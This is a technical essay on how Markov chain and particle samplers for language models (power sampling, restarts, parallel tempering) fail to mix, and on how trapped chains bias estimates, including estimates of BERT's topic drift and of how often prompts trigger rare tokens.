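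Varied answers are useful to anyone who can check several of them, but they are weak evidence of mixing. Each answer comes from a separate run with its own random starting text, so the answers would be about as varied as the starting texts even if every chain stayed close to where it started.

In the replication, which used eight runs per problem with Qwen3-4B-Base, the power sampler solved 400 of the 500 MATH500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling at τ = 0.6 solved 408. The power sampler solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and ordinary sampling solved ten that the power sampler missed. The power sampler's higher average accuracy therefore came mainly from solving the same problems more reliably.

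### Why accuracy is a poor test of mixing

Ji and colleagues illustrate the power distribution with an invented model that answers "what is the result of 2+2". The model starts by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. It answers correctly 95% of the time after planning and 55% after guessing. Of the four possible texts, the most probable is a plan followed by the correct answer, with probability 0.38. The table compares four ways of choosing a text, with α = 4 and τ = 1/4.

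| Method | Correct answers | Total variation distance from the power distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 71% | 0.17 |
| Low-temperature decoding | 74% | 0.38 |
| Exact power sampling | 86% | 0 |
| Always the most probable text | 100% | 0.45 |

A chain's accuracy doesn't measure its distance from the target. In this example, the most accurate method is the furthest from the target. A chain that found the most probable text and stayed there would always answer correctly, and running it until it mixed would lower its accuracy to 86%. In a real problem, the most probable text may be wrong, so a stuck chain could also be less accurate than the target.

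The results on the number of steps have the same problem. Karan and Du found that accuracy rose until the chain took ten steps per block and then stayed roughly level. The first two steps added 3 to 4 points, and the next eight added no more than that. Accuracy would level off like this whether the chain had mixed or had stopped moving. Karan and Du expected a chain with fewer steps to be further from the target, but they did not test whether ten steps were enough to reach it.

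Theory doesn't answer the question either. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), which adds a term to the power distribution, relies on the standard guarantee of convergence in the limit. That guarantee doesn't cover a run of ten steps. Ji and colleagues repeat Karan and Du's warning about exponential mixing times, as does *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), which adapts the algorithm to a different target.

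### What happens in 400 steps

Talwar and colleagues split the chain's acceptance ratio into two factors, A × B. A is the ratio of the proposed and current texts' probabilities under the power distribution. B corrects for how readily the model proposes each text. They compared the 400-step runs mentioned earlier with what they call a greedy hill-climber, which sets B to 1 and so accepts or rejects proposals using A alone.

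As α increased, A dominated the acceptance decisions, and the text's log-probability levelled off at high values. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the sampler improves reasoning by searching for probable texts rather than by converging to the power distribution.

The exact value of α may matter little, because the texts that the rule compares differ by tens of nats. If a new text is 20 nats less probable, A is about 10⁻¹³ at α = 1.5 and 2 × 10⁻³⁵ at α = 4. With B set to 1, a chain would almost never accept such a text in 400 steps at either value of α.

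This diagnosis is uncertain because a trace can also go flat when the chain has reached a text that holds most of the target's probability, where a correct chain would stay too. Running chains from different starting texts would help distinguish these cases, but the paper reports no such comparison.

The second concerns the proposals, because the paper doesn't give their temperature for this test. If the base model generates them at ordinary temperature, the full acceptance rule raises the probability ratio to the power α − 1 and the hill-climber raises it to α, so the two rules are almost the same at α = 4. With Karan and Du's low-temperature proposals, B also changes with α. The identity of Theodoropoulos and colleagues implies that B then cancels the direct effect of the tokens drawn, so acceptance can follow likelihood only because probable texts tend to have more concentrated predictions.

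These points count more against the claim that the published sampler is a greedy search than against the claim that it hasn't mixed. The sampler makes only ten proposals after the last block of a full-length answer. If a chain can stay near one text for 400 steps, ten steps are too few to remove the influence of a bad start.

### Particles instead of a chain

*Power-SMC* (2026) targets the power distribution without a Markov chain. It generates many partial answers, called particles, in parallel and weights each one to correct for the difference between the proposal and target distributions. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones and drops many of the light ones.

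The effective sample size measures how evenly the particles share the weight. If the weights W add up to 1, it is 1/ΣW². With 64 particles, it is 64 if all the weights are equal, and 8 if eight particles share all the weight equally.

*Power-SMC* proves that setting the proposal temperature to 1/α removes the random variation in weight that each new token would otherwise add. But particles with different beginnings still gain weight at different rates. When Talwar and colleagues ran the method with 64 particles at α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, repeated copying had left only six distinct prefixes among the particles. On one MATH500 problem, the samples' log-probabilities formed a narrow band that barely moved as α rose from 1.5 to 4, although the target changes considerably over that range.

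The effective sample size may not show this loss. After copying particles, the method makes all the weights equal, so the effective sample size returns to its maximum even if most particles are duplicates. Ahmadi and colleagues used a rule that lets the weights stay unequal within limits. With this rule, the average number of distinct final texts rose from 13.0 to 15.2 for 32 particles at α = 2 on MATH500.

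Particles have no energy barrier to cross, but the model seldom generates the texts that the power distribution favours, so a few particles end up representing nearly all of that distribution. The same rarity slows chains that rewrite whole endings.

### Would choosing the best of several answers do as well?

Talwar and colleagues compared *Power-SMC* with two simple selection methods, best-of-N with low-temperature answers and periodic selection. Periodic selection generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at α = 4. Its last column is for models Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned towards the power distribution.

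| Model and benchmark | Low temperature | Particles | Best-of-N | Periodic selection | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 63.1 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 70.0 | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 31.4 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 29.7 | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.1 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 32.6 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 43.6 |
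| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 29.4 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 26.5 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, periodic selection came within one point of the particle method for all three models, although it is not designed to sample from the power distribution. On GPQA, it did worse than low-temperature decoding every time. Ordinary best-of-N beat the particle method on GPQA by less than a point, and one GPQA question is worth half a point.

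These results don't include Karan and Du's Markov chain, so they can't show that best-of-N matches it. Ji and colleagues compared the two, with best-of-N choosing the most probable of 32 answers. The chain scored 0.4 to 6.4 points higher for all three models on all three benchmarks. However, their figures for the chain on the two Qwen models are identical to Karan and Du's, so those figures probably don't come from new runs. Zhou and colleagues' entropy-cut sampler also beat best-of-N in most settings when both generated similar numbers of tokens.

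The chain's advantage over best-of-N is the best answer its defenders have to Talwar and colleagues, since a literature search found no direct reply. But that advantage isn't evidence of mixing, because the chain may just be a better search method. It can keep a good beginning and try several endings, whereas best-of-N starts every answer from scratch.

### Is the power distribution a good target?

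Training a model to produce the power distribution could answer this question without a slow chain. Talwar and colleagues started from low-temperature decoding and trained a small set of additional weights to learn the missing factor ζ, which accounts for possible continuations. They raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4. Their training loss equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of distance from the target, plus an unknown constant, so it can show that the model is getting closer but not how far it still has to go. The evidence that it gets closer than *Power-SMC* is also indirect. On one MATH500 problem, the trained model's samples became more probable as α rose, as they should.

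Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct clearly benefited, with the best score on both benchmarks and a gain of 5.9 points over low-temperature decoding on GPQA. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct gained 1.9 points on MATH500 and lost 0.2 on GPQA, while the base Qwen model collapsed to very short answers. Talwar and colleagues infer that sharpening helps only when a model is already reasonably good at the task. In their own figures, both models that trained successfully beat best-of-N on GPQA, although the paper's text states the opposite.

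The fine-tuned Qwen model's pass@k fell as α increased, although mild sharpening at α = 1.5 improved it for large k. Karan and Du's chain, by contrast, matched the base model's pass@k at large k even with α = 4. The experiments used different models, but a chain that stops before reaching its target distribution would produce this difference.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue that the power distribution is the wrong target because it makes different derivations of the same answer compete. Suppose a model reaches the answer 7 by one derivation with probability 0.10, and 9 by twenty derivations with probability 0.02 each. Overall, 9 is four times as probable, but at α = 4 the power distribution favours 7 by 31 to 1 because it sharpens each derivation separately. Arzhantsev and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of an answer's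 derivations before sharpening, which favours 9 by 256 to 1. Their approximate sampler beat power sampling on mathematics and programming and ran up to 38 times faster. On mathematics, it came close to a simple majority vote.

Majority voting also performs well against power samplers in other studies. In Ji and colleagues' nine comparisons, a vote among 16 answers beat the Markov chain four times, lost four times and tied once. Ahmadi and colleagues chose an answer from the final particles of their runs either at random in proportion to weight, as the power distribution requires, or by a vote among distinct texts. The vote did at least as well in 28 of 30 comparisons. If the weights are a poor guide to which answers are correct, even a chain that mixed perfectly would have the same weakness.

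## What gets a chain across a barrier?

Running a trapped chain faster hardly helps it escape. *PreSTO* (Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng, 2026) sped up Karan and Du's sampler by generating several possible future proposals in one batch, before knowing which the chain would need. The median speed-up was 1.71 times, or 1.91 times with entropy cuts. The chain's transition probabilities stay the same, so it needs as many steps to escape as before. In the same running time, a chain 1.91 times as fast can cross a barrier only 0.65 nats higher.

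To escape sooner, a chain needs different moves or help from chains that run on a flatter distribution. Some of these changes also alter the distribution the chain samples from.

### Restarts

A restart replaces the chain's current text with a new one drawn from a fixed starting distribution. If the chain restarts with probability ε at each step, its mixing time is of order 1/ε, however high its barriers are, because the new text doesn't depend on any earlier text. But restarts also change the distribution the chain converges to.

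Steinhardt and Liang use a three-state chain to show how restarts can bias samples. The two outer states are equally probable, and a restart picks one of the three states at random. From the middle state, the chain goes to one side twice as often as to the other, so after a restart it settles on the two sides with probabilities 5/9 and 4/9. This imbalance shows up in the samples when restarts are much more frequent than crossings, and disappears when they are much rarer.

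For two basins and rare restarts, the long-run share of a basin is about

(εa + λw)/(ε + λ)

where a is the chance that a restart leads into the basin, w is the basin's share of the original target, and λ is the sum of the crossing probabilities in the two directions. In the three-state chain with δ = 10⁻⁴, λ is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The less favoured side then gets 49.6% of the samples if the chain restarts every 100,000 steps, but only 45.1% if it restarts every 1,000.

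The error is small here because restarts land on the two sides almost equally often, but it can be very large when the target is sharpened. In the earlier example of a single text at 20 nats and a million texts at 28 nats, the single text has nearly all the probability at α = 4, but ordinary generation produces it only once in 336 draws. If a chain restarts from ordinary generation every 1,000 steps and almost never crosses on its own, about 99.7% of its samples come from the broad basin, which has about 10⁻⁸ of the target's probability. The restarts in the BERT study can cause the same kind of error.

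Steinhardt and Liang prove that the long-run distribution gets steadily closer to the original target as the restart probability ε falls, and that it is never further from the target than the restart distribution is. They also bound the error. This bound is small only if ε is small compared with the chain's own rate of convergence, so restarts are safest when the chain would have mixed without them.

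A chain can avoid the bias by treating each restart as a proposal and applying the Metropolis-Hastings rule, but each proposal then rewrites the whole text, so the chain runs into the rejection trap. Steinhardt and Liang instead trained a model whose intended distribution already includes the restarts. On a task of inferring words from finger gestures on a touch screen, this raised character accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over Gibbs sampling, with a fifth as many samples. Their approach doesn't help someone who wants to sample from an existing model.

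### Letting a language model propose the rewrite

A proposal that changes several words together can skip the incoherent text between two basins. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah et al., 2023) gives the example of turning "How are you?" into Shakespearean English. One-word edits can reach "How art thou?" only through a mixed sentence such as "How art you?", which the chain is likely to reject. The paper's sampler instead uses a language model, Flan-T5-XXL, to paraphrase the whole sentence, then accepts or rejects the paraphrase.

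Testing the sampler required a target that also allows exact sampling, so the test used the distribution of paraphrases that another model, LLaMA-7B, gives for a 13-token sentence. After ten steps, the new sampler's texts had a mean energy closer to that of exact samples than a one-token sampler's texts had after 130 steps. This comparison counts only passes through LLaMA-7B, not the computation used to write the paraphrases. Similar energies also don't prove that a sampler visits the right basins in the right proportions.

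Forristal and colleagues changed the acceptance rule too. The correct rule uses the probability that the paraphraser would turn the new sentence back into the old one. Flan-T5-XXL often returns a sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain, so they substituted the probability that it would copy the old sentence. If the model copies with probability 0.5 but would reverse the edit with probability 0.001, the substitution makes the acceptance ratio 500 times too large. They acknowledge that the chain therefore loses the usual guarantee of convergence. In their style-transfer experiments, they also ran ten chains and kept the sentence with the lowest energy, so those results measure how well the method searches.

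Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST*, rewrite endings to sample good translations. Their main target ignores the language model's probabilities and weights each translation by e^(r/β), where r is a quality score from a separate model and β is a temperature. In a variant, they multiply this weight by the language model's probability. The probabilities of the old and new endings then cancel, and the acceptance probability becomes

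min{ 1, e^((r_new − r_old)/β) × (old length)/(new length) }

At β = 0.1, the chain has about a 14% chance of accepting a translation of the same length that scores 0.2 lower. In this variant, the language model's probabilities can't cause a rejection trap, although large differences in quality still can.

With the main target, the language model's probabilities don't cancel in the acceptance rule. Suppose two translations score equally well under this target, but the current ending is 20 nats less probable under the language model than the proposed one. The chain accepts the proposed translation only about once in 500 million attempts, because the rule corrects for how rarely the model would propose the reverse move.

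In experiments on translation between English and German or Russian, the average quality of the samples kept rising as the chains got longer, while the average for independent samples stayed the same. The rise implies that the shorter chains had not yet reached their target distribution. The published pseudocode adds a text to the sample only when the chain accepts a proposal. If the program does the same, it gives too little weight to texts where the chain stays for many steps.

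Rewriting endings can also keep a chain within hard constraints. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) generates each proposal with a decoder that blocks any token that would break a given grammar. Every proposal is therefore valid, whereas the tree search described earlier only steers proposals towards valid text. The Metropolis-Hastings rule then corrects the probabilities, so the chain converges to the model's distribution over valid texts. Blocking invalid tokens removes barriers made of ungrammatical text, but the chain can still reject a valid rewrite if it is improbable enough.

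### Following the gradient

Gradients speed up the search for a good edit. The earlier five-word sentence has about 241,000 possible one-word edits, and scoring them all would take one evaluation per edit. A gradient shows how the energy would change if the vector representing each word moved slightly. The sampler can use this to estimate the effect of every replacement at once.

The basic proposal of Du and colleagues scores each new text by half the predicted fall in energy minus a penalty for the distance between the old and new word vectors. It can change several words in one step, but it predicts their joint effect by adding their separate effects. In the earlier example, changing "Francisco" to "Angeles" raises the energy by 11 nats, and changing "San" to "Los" raises it by 12.6. Even if the gradient predicted both numbers perfectly, it would predict a rise of 23.6 nats for changing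 both words, when the energy actually falls by 0.2 nats. The proposal therefore gives a low probability to the one move that would cross the barrier.

Another problem with earlier gradient samplers for text was that they converged to the wrong distribution. COLD moved through continuous vectors that don't correspond to words, and MuCoLa rounded such vectors to the nearest words without correcting for the rounding. Du and colleagues computed the error for a toy language with two words, in which each word interacts only with its neighbours. COLD's long-run distribution was far from the target, while MuCoLa's came close for some step sizes but never matched it.

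Du and colleagues add a Metropolis-Hastings correction to their own proposal. In their experiments, samplers with the right long-run distribution generally wrote more fluent text and met the constraints better. This is evidence that the correction helps, but it doesn't show that the samplers cross barriers.

### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering runs several chains, called replicas, at different powers of the target distribution. The flatter replicas have lower barriers, so they move between basins more easily. Neighbouring replicas sometimes swap texts, so the sharpest replica can receive a text from another basin without crossing the barrier itself.

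Theodoropoulos and colleagues apply this to power sampling. Each replica rewrites endings at its own power, and the algorithm then proposes a swap between each pair of neighbours in turn. If the flatter replica has power α and text x, and the sharper one has power α′ and text x′, they swap with probability

min{ 1, exp[(α′ − α)(ln p(x) − ln p(x′))] }

The swap always happens if the flatter replica has the more probable text. Suppose instead that the replicas have powers of 2.15 and 2.4, and the log-probabilities of their texts are −120 and −110. The exponent is 0.25 × (−10) = −2.5, so they swap about 8% of the time. Between powers of 1 and 4, the same two texts would swap about once in 10¹³ attempts. The algorithm already has these log-probabilities, so a swap requires no extra model evaluations. The swap rule leaves each replica's target unchanged.

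At α = 4, the chain of three texts with a 10-nat barrier needed about 30 million years to get from A to B, while a replica at α = 1 crosses in 88 seconds on average. Because A and B are equally probable, a swap always succeeds when one replica is at A and the other is at B, so the α = 4 replica can reach B within minutes.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues used much shorter ladders. For AIME problems with Qwen3-8B, the powers were 1.8, 1.95, 2.15 and 2.4. A 10-nat barrier becomes 18 nats for the flattest replica and 24 for the sharpest, so the flattest crosses about 400 times as fast. For GPQA with the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the powers ranged only from 1.05 to 1.25, so the flattest replica would cross the same barrier about 7 times as fast as the sharpest. These samplers rewrite endings, so the figures only show how much a ladder can lower an energy barrier.

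It would help to extend the ladder down to α = 1, because a language model can generate independent texts there and needs no chain. But each gap has to be small enough for swaps to succeed. Theodoropoulos and colleagues approximate the average acceptance between two powers as

2Φ(−d/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and d is the area under the curve of the energy's standard deviation between the two powers. The best ladder in this approximation gives every neighbouring pair the same acceptance. If the standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/α, each power should be a fixed multiple of the one below it. In a test with five replicas, ladders tuned for equal acceptance gave the most accurate answers, followed by ladders with fixed multiples. Evenly spaced and random powers helped little.

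On AIME with Qwen3-8B, the replicas accepted 19% of swaps on average. If the approximation and the 1/α rule held down to α = 1, a ladder from 1 to 2.4 with the same acceptance rate would need about ten replicas instead of four.

A text also needs time to move from the flattest of four replicas to the sharpest. If each swap succeeds independently 19% of the time, a formula in the paper implies that this takes 26 rounds of swaps on average. The AIME runs made ten rounds for each block of 8,192 tokens. An approach that first appeared in the flattest replica late in an answer would therefore rarely reach the sharpest one before the run ended.

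Theodoropoulos and colleagues prove that their sampler eventually converges, but the proof relies on all the replicas rewriting their texts from the first token in the same round. With four replicas and texts of up to 32,768 tokens, this happens about once in 10¹⁸ rounds. As they point out, the theorem doesn't guarantee a small error in any practical run.

### What the swaps add

Four replicas use more compute than one chain, so a fair test has to give other methods the same amount. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-8B solved when each method could generate at least about as many tokens as parallel tempering. "No swaps" means that the replicas ran separately and the algorithm returned the most probable of their final texts.

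| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One longer chain | 85.6 | 59.1 | 75.3 |
| No swaps | 86.0 | 57.6 | 76.7 |
| Best-of-N | 84.6 | 56.5 | 72.8 |
| Parallel tempering | 88.0 | 60.1 | 78.3 |

The AIME differences are small. There are 60 problems, so each is worth 1.7 points. Parallel tempering solved about one more problem than the replicas without swaps, and about two more than the longer chain. Its score varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The consistency of the results is more persuasive, because swaps raised accuracy in all six comparisons across two models and three benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.6 points.

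However, the swaps may help mainly by selecting probable texts during generation, rather than by helping chains cross barriers. A swap that moves the more probable text to the sharper replica is always accepted, while the reverse can be rejected, so swaps tend to favor probable texts before the answers are complete. The version without swaps selects only once, at the end. Periodic selection, which did nearly as well as a particle sampler on MATH500, also works by keeping the most probable partial answers. Comparing parallel tempering with replicas that periodically copy their most probable text could separate the two effects.

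The extra replicas mainly increase memory use. On a programming benchmark, four replicas of Qwen3-8B used 3.7 times as much cache memory as one chain, but their updates took only 3% longer because the hardware processed them together.

### Exchanging beginnings

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, build a ladder of replicas that differ in text length instead of power. The first replica holds the first block of an answer, the next holds the first two blocks, and so on. When two neighboring replicas exchange texts, the longer text is cut by its last block and moves to the shorter replica, while the model adds one block to the shorter text before it moves to the longer replica.

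The acceptance rule compares only the new block with the deleted one. It weights each block by p^α/q, where p is the model's probability for the block and q is the probability that the proposal generates it. A new opening can therefore reach full length through a series of small decisions, whereas Karan and Du's sampler has to accept a complete new ending at once. He et al. attribute their method's faster improvement with extra computation, compared with the single chain, to this difference.

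Each replica still targets the power distribution for its own length, so the replicas for short texts may favour openings that lead to poor complete answers. A good opening that has low probability after one block will rarely move up to the replicas for longer texts.

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the exchange method solved 74.6% of problems, compared with 68.5% for low-temperature decoding and 77.0% for a particle sampler with the same budget. Best-of-N also did better than the exchange method and about as well as the particle sampler. The exchange method gave more varied answers, and as the number of answers per problem grew, it overtook the particle sampler in the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

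### When tempering fails

Parallel tempering works best if basins merge gradually as the power falls. They do in the all-pairs model with two languages. Just above the threshold at J = 2, the dominant language has only slightly more than half the tokens, and its share grows smoothly as J rises. With three or more languages, a version physicists call the mean-field Potts model, the change is abrupt.

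With ten languages, the threshold is J = 4.94, where texts that mix all the languages evenly have the same free energy as texts with 90% of their tokens in one language. The free-energy barrier between them is 0.071 nats per token, or 71 nats for a 1,000-token text. If J is 2 in the original model, sharpening reaches this threshold at α = 2.47.

To get from English to French, a text would have to move down the ladder, become a mixture, and then move back up as French. Below the threshold, texts dominated by French are extremely rare. Above it, they are common, but an evenly mixed text seldom gets there because its energy is much higher than that of the texts already at those powers. Adding replicas doesn't remove the barrier. Bhatnagar and Randall proved in *Torpid Mixing of Simulated Tempering on the Potts Model* (2004) that tempering can take exponentially long in the three-state version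 of this model.

Exponential growth can still be slow at practical lengths. With three languages, the barrier at the threshold is 0.0011 nats per token, so a text of 10,000 tokens has a barrier of only 11 nats. The theorem matters much more for texts with many competing alternatives than for texts with three.

Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, showed that tempering also mixes slowly when a distribution has very narrow and very wide peaks of comparable probability. They explain the Potts result in the same way, since texts dominated by any one language form a much narrower peak than evenly mixed texts do.

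A longer version of the earlier example shows the difficulty. Suppose one basin is a single text at 100 nats and the other has 10³⁰ texts at 140 nats. The two basins are equally probable at α = 1.73. At higher powers the single text dominates, but at α = 1 the model generates it about once in four trillion attempts. The flat replicas therefore almost never find it, even though they explore freely, while the sharp replicas would stay there if they found it but explore poorly.

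Text probably has some basins like this. Strings of full stops are highly probable for their length under both BERT and GPT-2, and there are few of them compared with ordinary sentences. More generally, sharpening is meant to favour texts that the model rarely generates. Tempering can still work if a model can improve an answer one independent choice at a time, because probability then moves gradually towards better texts as the power rises, and the replicas can follow it. Tempering fails if the good text appears only when many choices change together.

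The published swap rates don't show which case is typical. Across six models and six benchmarks, Theodoropoulos and colleagues report average acceptance rates between 19% and 58%, within the range usually recommended for parallel tempering. But if no replica has found the narrow basin, all the swaps are between texts in the broad one, and the acceptance rates still look good. Woodard and colleagues warn that common convergence checks can miss this kind of slow mixing.

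## What does a trapped chain report about a model?

A trapped chain samples its own basin well but doesn't measure how much probability lies elsewhere. Averages over the run settle on a steady value, and the usual error estimates shrink as the run gets longer. But that value is the average for the basin, which may be far from the average for the model.

### What the average converges to

If a Metropolis-Hastings chain never leaves a set S, detailed balance still holds between texts in S, so the chain's long-run distribution is the target restricted to S. Texts in S keep their relative probabilities, and all other texts get zero. A chain that rarely leaves S also comes close to this distribution before it leaves, as long as it moves around inside S much faster than it leaves. Under the same condition, a chain on BERT approximately follows its own long-run distribution restricted to S.

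If π(S) is the share of the target's probability in S, the error in an average is

(1 − π(S)) × (average inside S − average outside S)

The length of the run doesn't appear in this formula.

Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on texts of kind A and 30% on texts of kind B, with a high barrier between them. A chain that starts in B and stays there produces only B samples, so the estimated share of B is 100%. The error estimated from those samples is zero, because they are all of the same kind.

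Other averages are biased in the same way. If 10% of A texts and 60% of B texts contain a factual mistake, the rate for the model is 25%, but the chain in B gives an estimate of 60%. Increasing the number of independent samples from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error from 1.5 percentage points to 0.15, but the estimate is still 35 points too high.

Successive texts in a chain are not independent, so researchers use the correlation between earlier and later values to estimate how quickly this dependence fades. In a trapped run, the correlation reflects only movement inside the basin. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* used correlations between BERT's scores for successive sentences to help decide how far apart to take samples. This method detects a chain that repeats one sentence, because the same score recurs, but it can miss a chain that keeps rewording its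 text inside a larger basin.

### When several chains agree

Running more chains doesn't help if they all start in the same place. Ten chains trapped in B all give an estimate of 100% B, and their agreement is no evidence that they have covered the model's distribution. If five start in A and five in B, and none leaves, their combined estimate is 50% B, which is the mix of starting points the researcher chose.

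The influence of the starting points fades only when the chains cross often. Suppose a chain takes a million steps on average to leave B. To keep the 70/30 balance, it must take about 2.3 million to leave A. The table shows the average share of B over the whole run:

| Steps per chain | All start in B | Half start in each | All start in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 49.9% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 49% | 2% |
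| 1 million | 67% | 41% | 14% |
| 10 million | 35% | 31% | 28% |

If two chains differ by far more than their apparent errors, at least one of them has not covered the distribution. Agreement between chains is weaker evidence that they have covered it, and its strength depends on how varied their starting texts were.

Starting texts drawn from the model would fall in each basin in the right proportion on average, but we could then answer the question from those samples without running a chain. A small sample would also miss small basins. Ten starting texts would all miss a basin that holds 1% of the probability about 90% of the time.

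The reproduction-chain study checked convergence using chains that all started from Wikipedia sentences, although BERT's training data also included a large collection of books. If dialogue from novels formed a separate basin, the chains could all produce similar results without reaching it.

### How political is BERT?

Sana and colleagues used long runs to study which subjects BERT's chains drift into. They ran 50 chains at τ = 1 for 10,000 steps each, ten from each of five topics, none of them politics. Every 200 steps, a separate model, BART-large-MNLI, scored the text against nine topic labels. The baseline was 1/9, or 0.111, the score each label would get if all nine scored equally.

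| Starting topic | Starting topic's score, start | Starting topic's score, end | Politics score, start | Politics score, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.834 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.174 |
| Science | 0.682 | 0.068 | 0.003 | 0.056 |
| Health | 0.631 | 0.116 | 0.008 | 0.044 |
| Technology | 0.846 | 0.152 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| Sport | 0.763 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

The politics score rose above the baseline at least once in 46 of the 50 chains, and one reading reached 0.979. But at the end of the runs, only the food group had a mean score above the baseline, and the mean over all 50 chains was 0.070.

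Two chains account for the food result, with final scores of 0.876 and 0.497. The other eight averaged about 0.046, much like the other groups. With so few chains, the standard error of the food mean is at least 0.09, so its lead of 0.063 over the baseline could easily be due to chance.

The count of 46 depends heavily on the length of the runs. Each chain had 50 readings after the start. If each reading independently had a 5% chance of being above the baseline, about 46 of the 50 chains would cross it at least once. Runs a fifth as long would give about 20, and runs twice as long would give nearly 50. Readings from one chain aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows that nearly every chain can cross the baseline even if political text is uncommon.

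The count also depends on the classifier. With DeBERTa-v3 instead, 48 chains crossed the baseline. In both counts, a chain can cross the baseline without producing a text that is clearly about politics, because a classifier might give about 0.111 to every label when a text fits none of them. The paper's main text mentions nine labels, but its appendix lists eleven, which would lower the baseline from 0.111 to 0.091. The food group would still be the only one above it at the end.

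The politics score rose in all five groups, but this is weak evidence that BERT is biased towards politics. The starting texts were about other subjects, so a chain that moved far enough from its starting text would probably score higher on politics with or without such a bias. A better test would compare politics with the other labels, but Sana and colleagues don't report how many chains crossed the baseline for each of those.

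They interpret the fall in the starting topics' scores as a sign that the chains lost their original subject. The loss is clearest for food and science. In the other three groups, the starting topic still scored above the baseline and well above politics. Some of those chains may have stayed near their original subject, or BERT may write about sport, health and technology fairly often regardless of the starting topic. The scores for sport in chains that started elsewhere would help tell these explanations apart.

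Sana and colleagues describe politics as a basin that chains often reach, but not as an "absorbing endpoint", a set of texts that chains enter and never leave. Their results support this, since most chains that crossed the baseline can't have ended on strongly political text. Political text can still hold a chain for some time. In a separate example, a chain was trapped from step 8,000 in a self-contradictory text about a Supreme Court nomination.

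A smaller comparison, with five chains per topic, gave different results for other models. On RoBERTa, the final politics score was above the baseline for technology (0.198) and health (0.112). On ModernBERT, it was below the baseline for every topic, and the chains more often drifted into instructions or code. With five chains, a single strongly political text can raise a group's mean by almost 0.2, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

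The study therefore shows that chains on BERT often reach text that a classifier rates as at least slightly political, even when they start from unrelated subjects. It doesn't show how much of BERT's long-run distribution is political. Estimating that share would require averaging over whole runs, long enough that the averages no longer depended on the starting topic.

### Missing some of the prompts that trigger a behaviour

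Chains over inputs can have the same problem. Wu and Hilton used such chains to estimate how often random prompts make a model choose a rare token. They give the example of a model that scores the token highly only if the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. Prompts ending in "cat cat" and "dog dog" then belong to separate families, because a chain that replaces one token at a time has to pass from one to the other through "dog cat" or "cat dog", where the rare token's score is lower.

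If the mismatch lowers the score by 10 and the words are equally common, the barrier is 10/T nats, where T is the temperature in the chain's target distribution. Wu and Hilton tuned T to values between 0.67 and 3.34, so this barrier would be between 3 and 15 nats. Each of their chains took 3,072 steps, far too few to cross a 15-nat barrier reliably.

Suppose the triggering prompts fall into two families, with total probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁸. A method that adds up the probabilities of the triggers it finds gives a fifth of the true value if it finds only the first family, and zero if it finds neither.

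A trapped chain can also give an estimate that is too high. Wu and Hilton's estimate is

(sum of e^(−M/T) over sampled prompts that trigger the token) / (sum of e^(−M/T) over all sampled prompts)

where M is the token's score. If every sample comes from one region of prompts, this converges to the rate at which ordinary prompts in that region trigger the token. If the region contains half of all ordinary prompts and only the first family, the estimate is 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is too low. If the region contains just 1% of ordinary prompts, the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or twenty times too high. The denominator comes from their method of estimating the normalising constant, and they found that the choice of method made little difference in practice.

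They ran 32 chains for each token, starting from random prompts. This helps, but if only 1% of starts lead to a particular family, there is a 72% chance that all 32 chains miss it.

On the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that methods that search over prompts often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Their alternative, which runs chains over the model's internal activations, gave zero less often, but it may visit activations that don't correspond to any prompt. Some of its estimates were still far too low. Parulekar and Liu attribute this mainly to a poor fit between their assumed distribution of activations and the real one, not to slow mixing. Part of their evidence is acceptance rates and correlations within runs, which can look good even when a chain misses a basin.

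*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often prompts produce extreme responses, such as answers of at least 20,000 tokens. When such answers are rare, the method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. The shortest of those 100 answers sets a minimum length. Chains that start from the 100 prompts generate 900 more and reject any whose answer is below the minimum. The method then repeats the selection with a higher minimum. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the minimum rose from 878 to 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000 tokens, and the estimated probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴.

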